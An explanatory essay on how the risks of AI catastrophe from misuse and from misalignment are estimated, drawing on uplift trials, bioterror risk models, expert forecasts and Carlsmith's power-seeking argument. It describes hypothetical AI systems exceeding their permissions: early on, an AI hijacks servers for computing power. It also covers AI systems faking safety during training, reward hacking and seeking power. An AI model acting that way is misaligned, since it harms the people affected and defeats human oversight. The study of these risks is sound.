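# AI catastrophe from capable tools and from human-like agents: how the two risks are assessed for probability and severity

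## The two pictures of AI risk and how a risk is measured

Researchers and governments describe two ways that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. In one, called misuse, people deliberately use an AI system to do damage. In the other, called misalignment, the system acts on aims that conflict with those of its designers, its users or humanity. Because the two have different causes, evidence about one is often of little use in assessing the other. A probability of "AI catastrophe" may refer to either risk or to both together.

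The same ability can appear in both pictures of AI risk. AI systems can find software flaws that criminals could exploit, according to a press release that the news agency AAP carried, and in 2025 an AI agent finished in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition. Suppose such a system finds an unknown flaw in the software of a company that stores patient records for several hundred hospitals. In the first case, an extortion gang asks for the flaw. The system gives the gang a description and working attack code, and the gang locks the records and demands money. In the second case, nobody wants an attack. An engineer tells the system to finish a huge calculation by Friday. When the system runs short of computing power, it uses the flaw to take over the company's servers, so the hospitals lose their records in this case too.

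An assessor of the first case asks how many such gangs exist and whether they could have found the flaw without AI. Those questions don't help in the second case, where the assessor needs to know why a harmless instruction led to a break-in and whether anyone could have noticed and stopped it.

There are also mixed cases, in which people supply the aim and an AI system carries out the action. The gang could hand the whole job to a system that picks its own targets, and this would still be misuse, because people wanted the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) also allows that someone might deliberately build or instruct a system to undermine human control.

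### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky gave a much-discussed answer to the second question in 2012. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend the institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of AI. He complained that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent, and he defined each as a program with two steps. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing set of data D. In the second step, an agent executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions would also score well.

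Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. Nothing in the program would make it trick the driver, and Karnofsky thought it would be a category error to say that such a program wants anything. He thought most software worked this way, or could, because programmers can usually separate calculating an action from executing it, and leave out the execution. He concluded that a very intelligent system in "tool mode" could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than the same system in "agent mode".

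The idea had come up a year earlier, in an exchange between Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). Jaan Tallinn is a programmer who took the danger of an AI disaster very seriously. Karnofsky sketched a two-line program that would compute a prediction from the data and a hypothetical action, then print it. He called it "an enormously dangerous entity" because it would serve any user's wishes, good or bad, and he worried more that somebody would use it to take over the world than that it would escape control. Tallinn worried about how easily the program could be turned into an agent. Someone would only have to attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the predictor for what to send over the internet to bring about some result, such as less oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends it.

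So the person who proposed tools as protection against the second picture of catastrophe also saw them as a route to the first. Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, soon examined whether tools do offer that protection.

The distinction between tools and agents is easy to see in current products. The same language model works as a tool when it drafts an email for someone to read and send, and as an agent when it has permission to send the email, read the reply and act on it.

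### What "human-like" adds

Karnofsky's second step is easy to satisfy. A stock-control program that computes the cheapest order of printer paper and then places the order satisfies it, but nobody expects that program to seize power. The agent in the second picture of catastrophe is usually more like a person, in that it is a single actor that keeps its goals over time, makes plans and understands its own situation. Definitions of these properties should not assume that the agent has a human mind.

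In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) defines *agentic planning* as making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. His standard case is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. What a thermostat does is not close enough to this to count. A text generator that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't count either, unless it chooses its words to promote some objective. Carlsmith allows that a system that can only answer questions could be a planner if it chooses its answers this way. Such a system would look just like Karnofsky's tool from the outside, because it only prints text, but it would have an aim behind its answers, and the absence of any such aim was the one feature that made Karnofsky think tools were safe.

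Self-awareness is defined functionally here. Carlsmith uses the term *strategic awareness*, which a system has if the models it plans with are good enough for it to work out what would follow if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. Bengio and colleagues use the broader term *situational awareness* for a system's ability to access and use information about itself, its context or how others can modify it, such as the fact that it is being tested. They define this by observable outputs alone and assume nothing about consciousness. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat agency in general the same way. A robot can cross a room and do complicated things in it without holding human-like beliefs about the room.

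Lasting goals are harder to identify, because a system may pursue one goal in one conversation and a different one in the next. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) treats a stable personality and goals that stay consistent over time and across contexts as signs of a human-like system, and sharp changes in behaviour between contexts as evidence against. It considers only whether a system appears to have such goals, and the reality may be quite different.

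The remaining feature is unity, or whether a system counts as one agent. A person has one body, but a developer can run thousands of copies of the same AI model at once. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, identifies an AI agent by the continuity of its goals rather than by physical continuity. By that test, a thousand copies pursuing the same goal might count as a single agent, and one copy whose goals changed every hour might not remain the same agent for a day.

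All of these properties come in degrees, and a system can have one without the others. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, is a planner by Carlsmith's definition, but it has no strategic awareness because it models only the board. His definition also includes planners whose objectives change with circumstances, planners that have no objective until someone sets a task, and planners made up of many parts, none of which plans. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) makes a similar point about persistence, autonomy, goal-direction and operation in open environments. Older software had each of these separately, while today's agents combine all four in one general-purpose system.

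This is one reason why questions like "will AI be agentic?" get confusing answers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions of an agent from computer science. The definitions range from anything that senses its environment and acts on it, such as a thermostat, to simulated characters that cook breakfast and reflect on past days. They prefer to grade systems separately on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. An argument that agents could cause a catastrophe may require high scores on only some of these scales, and anyone making it should specify which.

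### Probability, severity and expected loss

The word "risk" also has several meanings. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes four: an unwanted event that may occur, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. Official definitions tend to combine probability and consequences. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and the severity of that harm, and Bengio and colleagues use nearly the same words. Neither definition mentions a period of time, but any estimate needs one, because a flood is much more likely within a century than within a year.

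Multiplying probability by harm gives an *expected loss*. In Kasirzadeh's example, a language model has a 1% chance of giving wrong medical advice and the average liability claim is $500,000, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation (if every piece of wrong advice leads to a claim). When several outcomes are possible, the expected loss is the sum of probability times harm for each outcome. The table does this with invented numbers for an imaginary forecaster considering the next five years.

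| Worst outcome in the period | Probability | Deaths | Probability × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths | 94% | 0 | 0 |
| Attack on infrastructure | 5% | 10,000 | 500 |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.9% | 5 million | 45,000 |
| Human extinction | 0.1% | 8 billion | 8,000,000 |
| **Expected loss** | | | **8,045,500** |

More than 99% of the expected deaths come from the least likely row. If the forecaster lowered the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 0.01%, the expected loss would fall from about eight million deaths to about 850,000, yet hardly anyone can tell those two probabilities apart by introspection. The second picture of AI risk has this problem. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control over AI systems as a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity", so its row would have a huge figure for the harm and no agreed figure for the probability.

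### Chains of steps

Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to read off a frequency, so assessors often break a scenario into steps and estimate each one. This requires *conditional probability*, the probability of one step given that the earlier steps have happened. For two steps the rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

In the earlier example, the extortion gang has a 50% chance of obtaining a capable AI system. Its attack succeeds 60% of the time with the system and 10% of the time without it. The chance that the gang both gets the system and succeeds is therefore 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. The overall chance of a successful attack, with or without AI, is 35%. Multiplying the 50% by this overall figure would give 17.5%, which is much too low, because the chance of success depends on whether the gang has the system. The probabilities of linked steps can be multiplied only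 if each one already takes account of the steps before it.

Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI has six premises, and he makes each one after the first conditional on those before it. Multiplying the probabilities of six premises gives 53% if each is 90% likely, and 12% if each is 70% likely. Carlsmith lists reasons for caution about this method. People find it hard to imagine having learned that the earlier premises were true, so they may treat dependent premises as independent. If they also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, splitting the argument into more premises lowers the result without justification. The feared outcome could also happen without one of the premises being true, so the product is a lower bound on the probability of that outcome. But Carlsmith also points out that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong.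 He tries his own argument with fewer premises as a check.

### Catastrophic and existential harm

*Catastrophic* harm is harm above a stated threshold, which varies between studies. In a survey of 272 AI experts that *Prioritizing Risks from AI* summarises, an outcome was catastrophic if it involved more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". A cyberattack that killed nobody but cost $120 billion would qualify, so a 10% chance of catastrophe in this sense could mean a smaller chance of a million deaths.

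Kasirzadeh, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines an *existential* catastrophe as human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. One million deaths would not by themselves meet this definition, because they would be about one person in 8,000 and humanity would recover. An existential catastrophe also need not kill many people at the time. If AI systems took permanent control of the world's affairs and left everyone alive, Carlsmith thinks this would very probably be existential, but a count of deaths would not include it. He makes this judgment a separate premise because some readers might dispute it, such as those who expect the AI systems to create a good future.

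Ord pictures an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh argues that smaller AI-driven disruptions, none of which has to be catastrophic on its own, could also build up, weakening institutions and economies until a modest shock caused an irreversible collapse.

Two people with the same beliefs can therefore report very different probabilities. The forecaster in the table would put the chance of catastrophe at 6% if the threshold were 10,000 deaths, 1% if it were a million, and 0.1% if it were extinction.

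The time horizon also affects the estimate. In the survey whose results MIT FutureTech publishes, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years 2025 to 2030. Carlsmith, writing in 2021, asked about the period up to 2070. If someone believes that a given disaster has a 1% chance of happening in every year that it has not yet happened, the chance over *n* years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 4.9% over five years and 39% over forty-nine. A constant yearly chance is a crude model of a fast-changing technology, but these two figures differ only because they cover different numbers of years.

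Estimates also depend on what the question assumes. The survey asked for probabilities under "business as usual", with governments and organisations continuing their existing practices. An expert who thinks those practices would end in disaster, but expects governments to change them in time, should give a high probability under that assumption and a lower one when asked simply what will happen.

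## How capable tools could cause a catastrophe, and how that probability is estimated

The case for worrying about AI as a tool rests largely on the dangers of other technologies. AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-term effects of AI, makes this case in *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). It starts from three premises: some technologies other than AI would endanger humanity if anyone developed them, AI will markedly speed up the development of harmful technologies, and AI will markedly widen access to them. The group concludes that AI development poses an existential risk.

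If the premises are true, the danger is greater, but they don't establish how much greater. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists two further objections. First, developing a catastrophic technology may not make its use very likely; for example, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Second, technologies destructive enough to cause extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI. The second objection doesn't apply to catastrophes short of extinction.

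### Four versions of the argument

The simplest version of the argument is that if AI speeds up the development of dangerous technologies, humanity will face them sooner. People can already foresee some of these technologies, such as engineered plagues, and others will probably emerge. AI Impacts counters that an AI that supplies general intellectual labour should also speed up work on reducing these risks. The group offers no evidence on whether the dangers or the defences would speed up more, and the answer probably depends on the technology. A software company can use the same AI system as its attackers to find the same flaw and release a fix within days, but a vaccine that an AI designs in an afternoon still has to be tested, manufactured and given to billions of people.

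A second version of the argument is that advanced AI could give small groups extreme destructive power, either directly or by producing another technology that does, without giving everyone else a defence. Some people would like to destroy humanity or would risk it for other aims. AI Impacts replies that nobody knows how much this raises the chance of disaster, and that many technologies speed up progress, so AI may be no worse than the others. The comparison with other technologies affects whether AI deserves special blame, but it doesn't make the danger any smaller.

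AI might also remove the need for accomplices. Large projects have always needed many workers, which hinders any project that most people would refuse to join, especially if others would work to stop it, as with genocide. With AI doing the labour, a few people could attempt genocide. AI Impacts objects that this argument describes an effect but not its strength. The argument also applies more to AI agents under human direction than to tools, since people still have to do the labour if a tool only gives advice.

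In the last version, AI speeds up the discovery of powerful technologies, and the more of these there are, the greater the risk of a catastrophic accident. AI Impacts lists no counterargument, but the number of accidents also depends on how careful people are, and a system that can write a laboratory procedure can also check one for mistakes. Estimates of misuse exclude accidents because they count only deliberate harm.

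### Turning the argument into a probability

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces a route from an AI model with knowledge of weapons, through the release of a weapon, to mass injury and death. Chin attaches no probabilities, and a map like this is still useful for finding places to intervene. Anyone who wants a yearly probability has to put a number on each step:

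expected catastrophes per year = N × a × s × u × h

Here N is the number of people or groups who intend mass harm, a is the number of attempts each of them makes in a year, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds without AI. Uplift, u, is the number of times more likely success becomes with AI, compared with the best help available without it. The last factor, h, is the chance that a successful attack does enough harm to pass the threshold. If attempts are independent of each other, the probability of at least one catastrophe in a year is

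1 − (1 − s × u × h)ᴺᵃ

which is close to the simple product as long as the product is small.

This example uses invented numbers and defines a catastrophe as an attack that kills at least a million people. Suppose 200 groups want to cause one, and each makes an attempt once every ten years on average, for a total of 20 attempts a year. Without AI, 0.5% of attempts succeed and 10% of the successful ones kill at least a million people, so the annual probability of a catastrophe is about 1%. If AI triples the success rate, the probability rises to about 3%, so AI adds two percentage points. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

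| Input (invented) | Low | Central | High | Annual probability with AI, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with intent (N) | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 0.3% to 25.9% |
| Attempts per group per year (a) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5% to 5.8% |
| Success without AI (s) | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% | 1.2% to 5.8% |
| Uplift (u) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1.0% to 4.9% |
| Harm passes the threshold (h) | 3% | 10% | 30% | 0.9% to 8.6% |

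Doubling any input roughly doubles the result, so the number of groups affects it most because that input has the widest range. Even if an experiment established that uplift is exactly 3, the annual probability could still be anywhere from 0.3% to 26%. An uplift of 3, which triples the chance of success, adds 0.2 percentage points if there are 20 groups and about 16 points if there are 2,000.

The inputs may also depend on each other. If AI makes success three times as likely, and twice as many groups try because their odds are better, the risk rises about sixfold.

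### An estimate for lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, puts numbers into a formula of this kind for one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. Past cases are of little help in estimating the probability, because nobody has caused an epidemic this way and, by one count that Righetti cites, biological terrorism killed nine people between 1970 and 2019.

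Since he can't count would-be attackers, he starts with everyone who has the money to try, sorts them by education, and estimates how many could make a virus in a laboratory and how many of those would want to. He then imagines a future AI that coaches people. With its help, the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesise an influenza virus rises by ten percentage points, and they write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. The table gives his central estimates before and after such an AI arrives, assuming no new safeguards.

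| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would try in a given year, per million capable people | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The last two factors in the probability are the chance of succeeding outside the laboratory, where the police might intervene, and the chance that a released virus takes off. The first is about two in three for the PhDs and between a quarter and a third for everyone else. (Righetti's tables label these figures as the share of people who would be stopped, but his totals come out roughly right only if they are the share who succeed.) The second is 20%.

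The resulting annual probability is 0.15% without the AI coach (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and about 1% with it (0.15% to about 13%). The coach increases the number of people who could carry out the technical work elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups whose members seldom try. Multiplying out the central figures shows that biology PhDs account for roughly three quarters of the risk without the coach, while science and engineering graduates account for about 60% with it.

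Righetti estimates 2,000 expected deaths a year without the coach and 14,000 with it. These figures are medians from his simulations and probably understate the expected loss. For the case without the coach, multiplying his 0.15% annual probability by the 2.5 million deaths he assumes for an average epidemic gives 3,750 deaths a year. If the AI could also help find new viruses, the annual probability would rise only slightly further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths would rise to about 52,000 a year because he assumes the epidemics would be deadlier.

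He also tested the effect of raising inputs separately and together. Raising only the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% keeps expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their willingness to one in a million keeps them below 33,000. Raising both results in more than 100,000 expected deaths a year. Willingness is among the inputs with the weakest evidence, and he notes that security agencies may hold private data on it.

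Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% without the coach and 0.6% with it. They had read Righetti's draft first, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be. Some reviewers' ranges for the same input didn't overlap. The model leaves out states, better-resourced groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person.

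### What the uplift trials measured

Researchers can test uplift more directly than the other inputs, by giving AI to some people but not others and comparing the results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran such a test in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading large language models (LLMs) with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the novices attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells.

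Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This result is poor evidence that AI has no effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, and so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the top of that interval, AI would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 17%, a ten-point rise like the one in Righetti's scenario.

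The participants with AI did get further along. In cell culture (keeping cells alive over several generations), 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps monitored. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants had particular trouble assembling pieces of DNA, a task for which the models often proposed the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

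AI helped novices far more on tasks done entirely at a computer, with no lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Forty-seven of them worked either with AI or without it, while the other ten switched between the two from task to task. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. Language models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the full benefit of the models.

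*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review article, draws the same contrast between digital analysis and laboratory work. It also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, trials on novices miss some of the people who matter most. Trained biologists account for most of the risk in Righetti's starting estimate, so doubling their success rate would raise the estimated risk more than doubling any other group's.

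Other trials test only written plans. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues from Amazon and Nemesys Insights asked people with little or no relevant education to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Some had AI from the start, some had it only on the second day, and some had only public tools. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. The AI's instructions were sometimes rated as highly as an expert teacher's, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks. Expert-level instructions add little if the user could have produced an equally good plan without them.

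The researchers gave participants in that study a weapon, a target and an attacker's life story, so the plans are no evidence of whether real attackers would choose a weapon and target well or carry out the attack. An attack also needed to cause only 100 casualties to count, far below any catastrophic threshold.

The result also depends on what the AI is compared with. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared Beam, a new model, with Kimi K3, an existing one, as a planning aid for novices. The trial was small and its result was not statistically significant. Comparison with a rival model is suited to deciding whether releasing Beam would add to the danger, but it can't measure how much AI as a whole has added. A series of models, each slightly more helpful than the last, could produce a large uplift that no single comparison would detect.

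Even a good trial may overestimate or underestimate what real attackers could do. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. On the other hand, many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well, as Righetti, a senior author of that trial, points out in a commentary for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Outside developers can also spend months building tools that make a model more useful. Righetti wants trials with teams of experts, although experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define. Four new leading models came out while the 2025 trial was running, and the models it tested are now well over a year old.

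### What forecasters made of the evidence

No trial can measure how many people want to start an epidemic, so assessors have to rely on forecasts. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. It asked them how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives the median expert's estimate as 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

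Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the forecasts meant that the median expert should now put the probability at close to 1.5%.

A later panel gave a much lower number. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had passed the test. The panel's median for 2028 was 0.3%, even though the question was broader, since it also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion and explicitly included accidents. The middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The two panels had different mixes of people, which may explain part of the gap between their forecasts, but the gap is still a reason to distrust forecasts of the form "if AI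 passes this test, the risk will be five times higher".

Parry and colleagues also asked the panel to predict the results of the 2025 laboratory trial before they came out. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it, while the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

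The forecasters then imagined a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%, whereas in the simple formula a fivefold increase in success multiplies the risk by almost five. The change was probably smaller because the forecasters attributed much of the risk to skilled people and accidental releases, which novices' success rates don't affect.

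Safeguards lowered the forecasts about as much as AI raised them. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to evade and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. This gives some support to the view that defence can keep up, but these defences are rules that companies and governments have to adopt, which faster research alone would not bring about.

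### Cybercrime

Unlike biological terrorism, cybercrime is common, and its victims report their losses. The FBI recorded $10.3 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts in May and June 2026 how these figures would grow.

| Year | Median forecast if AI progress is slow | Median forecast if AI progress is rapid |
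|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The $24 billion gap in 2031 is an estimate of what faster progress would add, not of AI's whole contribution, because the slow scenario already includes AI that capably assists human workers. Many respondents expected deception to drive the losses, through faked voices and videos, automated choice of victims and personalised messages. Those who forecast high losses argued that AI favours attackers because old computer systems are still in use and people are easy to fool.

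These forecasts give only a total, without separate figures for the number of criminals, their attempts or their success rate. Losses from many separate frauds could reach $70 billion in a year without any single event being a catastrophe. The catastrophic case would be one attack that disabled many systems at once, such as a region's power supply. Its probability depends on how far a failure in one system spreads to others, and a count of reported fraud contains almost no information about that.

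## How agents with their own goals could cause a catastrophe, and how that probability is estimated

An agent with its own goals could cause a catastrophe that no person intended, so assessors start from an argument instead of a count of attackers. AI Impacts sets out the common version, which it calls the argument from competent non-aligned agents. The first premise is that people will build AI systems that pursue goals autonomously. The second is that people won't work out how to give these systems goals compatible with human welfare and values. The third is that developers will build or select the systems to be highly competent, so the systems will gain the power to achieve their goals. If all three are true, AI systems will mostly control the future and direct it against people's long-run interests.

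Few people now dispute the premise about building agents, since companies already sell them. The premise about goals is harder to judge. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe two ways that training can produce an unwanted goal. In *reward misspecification*, developers accidentally reward the wrong behaviour. One system was supposed to win a boat race but was rewarded for points, and it learned to steer in circles collecting them. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is fine, but the system learns a goal that matches it only in the training environment. A system trained to gather apples and avoid monsters learned to pick up shields, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters.

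Both failures are real, but neither system had a terrible goal. AI Impacts objects that AI systems may not tend to have goals that are bad for humans. A goal can also be slightly wrong without being dangerous. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of a system that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea.

Competence might lead to power in several ways. Bales and colleagues suggest that a system could be far better than people at useful tasks such as designing weapons or making money. Systems that are easy to copy could also form a huge cooperating population, or people could hand over power voluntarily because the systems do good work. AI Impacts replies that competence is one of many forms of power and may not beat all the others. It adds that the argument also seems to apply to corporations, which people don't usually consider an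 existential risk. Carlsmith partly answers the comparison with corporations by arguing that human abilities limit them and human values guide them, and that neither would be true of an organisation made up entirely of AI systems.

Some versions of the argument also include a rapid rise in AI ability. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct one in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself until it can anticipate any attempt to correct it. Carlsmith puts less weight on such a rapid rise and on the idea that one system or group comes to dominate the world. His argument can also apply to gradual progress and to many separate systems.

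### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability for the period up to 2070, assuming the earlier premises were true. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment had superforecasters estimate probabilities for the same premises, and Carlsmith published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table uses Thorstad's short names for the premises.

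| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Possibility:** people can afford to build strategically aware planners that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 80% |
| **Incentives:** there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| **Alignment difficulty:** it is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
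| **Power-seeking:** some deployed systems do seek power this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| **Disempowerment:** this grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| **Catastrophe:** the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **0.2%** |

Carlsmith's estimate for alignment difficulty is 40%. Alignment could be difficult because developers train a system on behaviour they can measure, without seeing or directly controlling its objectives. But training hard against any visible power-seeking might do much to prevent it. A system could pretend to be safe during this training, but Carlsmith considers that a fairly specific behaviour. The system would have to care about what happens after its release, gain enough from being released, and avoid detection by people who are looking for deception.

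He puts power-seeking at 65%. He expects the less responsible developers to use risky systems and pressure others to follow, but he also expects smaller failures to serve as warnings, and companies have good reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. Damage on that scale is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina but still far short of disempowering humanity, so he gives that next step only 40%.

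He asked readers not to rely heavily on these figures. His result ranged from about 1% with low estimates for the premises to about 40% with high ones, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, but did not publish new figures for the separate premises.

In late 2025 Carlsmith left the funder Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic. His post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* gives a "double-digit" percentage probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. This estimate isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones because it has no end date and doesn't depend on the six premises. His later essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* still treats loss of control as a realistic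 danger.

### Where the estimates diverge

Open Philanthropy also asked other people to review the report, and twelve of them gave overall probabilities. These ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares, who has long worked on the dangers of AI), with a median a little under 3%.

The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%. Their probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's. But they put the chance of the remaining premises, given the first three, at 0.5%, compared with his 25%. So they thought it fairly likely that people would be able to build dangerous systems, would want to, and would find safe ones much harder to make, but they didn't expect this to end in disaster.

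Carlsmith became somewhat more sceptical of his own view after seeing these results, but he didn't find the superforecasters' written arguments very persuasive. He also regarded their 40% for the last premise as largely a philosophical judgment, so he saw less reason to defer to it. Replacing it with his 95% would raise the product of their estimates only to 0.5%, so most of the disagreement is about whether people can contain the failures.

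The next table changes the probabilities of two of Carlsmith's premises and keeps his figures for the other four. The low value for alignment difficulty comes from the reviewer Ben Garfinkel, and the low value for disempowerment comes from the superforecasters. Both high values come from another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo.

| | Disempowerment 5% | Disempowerment 40% | Disempowerment 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
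| **Alignment difficulty 15%** | 0.2% | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| **Alignment difficulty 40%** | 0.6% | 5.1% | 12.2% |
| **Alignment difficulty 75%** | 1.2% | 9.6% | 22.9% |

These two premises can change the result by a factor of about 95. The premises that powerful agents will be possible and that people will have incentives to build them matter much less, because Carlsmith already considered both likely. Much of what they describe has happened since 2021, but setting both to 100% would only raise his original estimate from 5.1% to 9.9%.

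### Does splitting the argument make the number too low?

Splitting an argument into many steps can make its conclusion look too unlikely. Carlsmith warned about the biases that cause this, and his critics call them the *multiple-stage fallacy*. People are particularly likely to make this mistake when one underlying fact affects several steps.

Suppose a disaster requires four failures in a row, and each has a 20% chance if governments are competent and an 80% chance if they aren't. A forecaster who considers the two cases equally likely, and looks at each failure separately, will give each one a 50% chance. Multiplying these figures gives about 6%, but the true chance of disaster is about 21%. The mistake is to keep using 50% after the first failure, even though that failure is evidence that governments are incompetent. The correct conditional probabilities are 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%.

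The superforecasters' answers may contain some of this error, since their direct estimate of 1% was five times the product of the probabilities they gave the premises. The method of combining answers could also explain part of the gap, because a product of medians needn't equal the median of each person's product. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, while his overall estimate was 65%. Carlsmith checked his own estimate using a version with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%, but he admitted that he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

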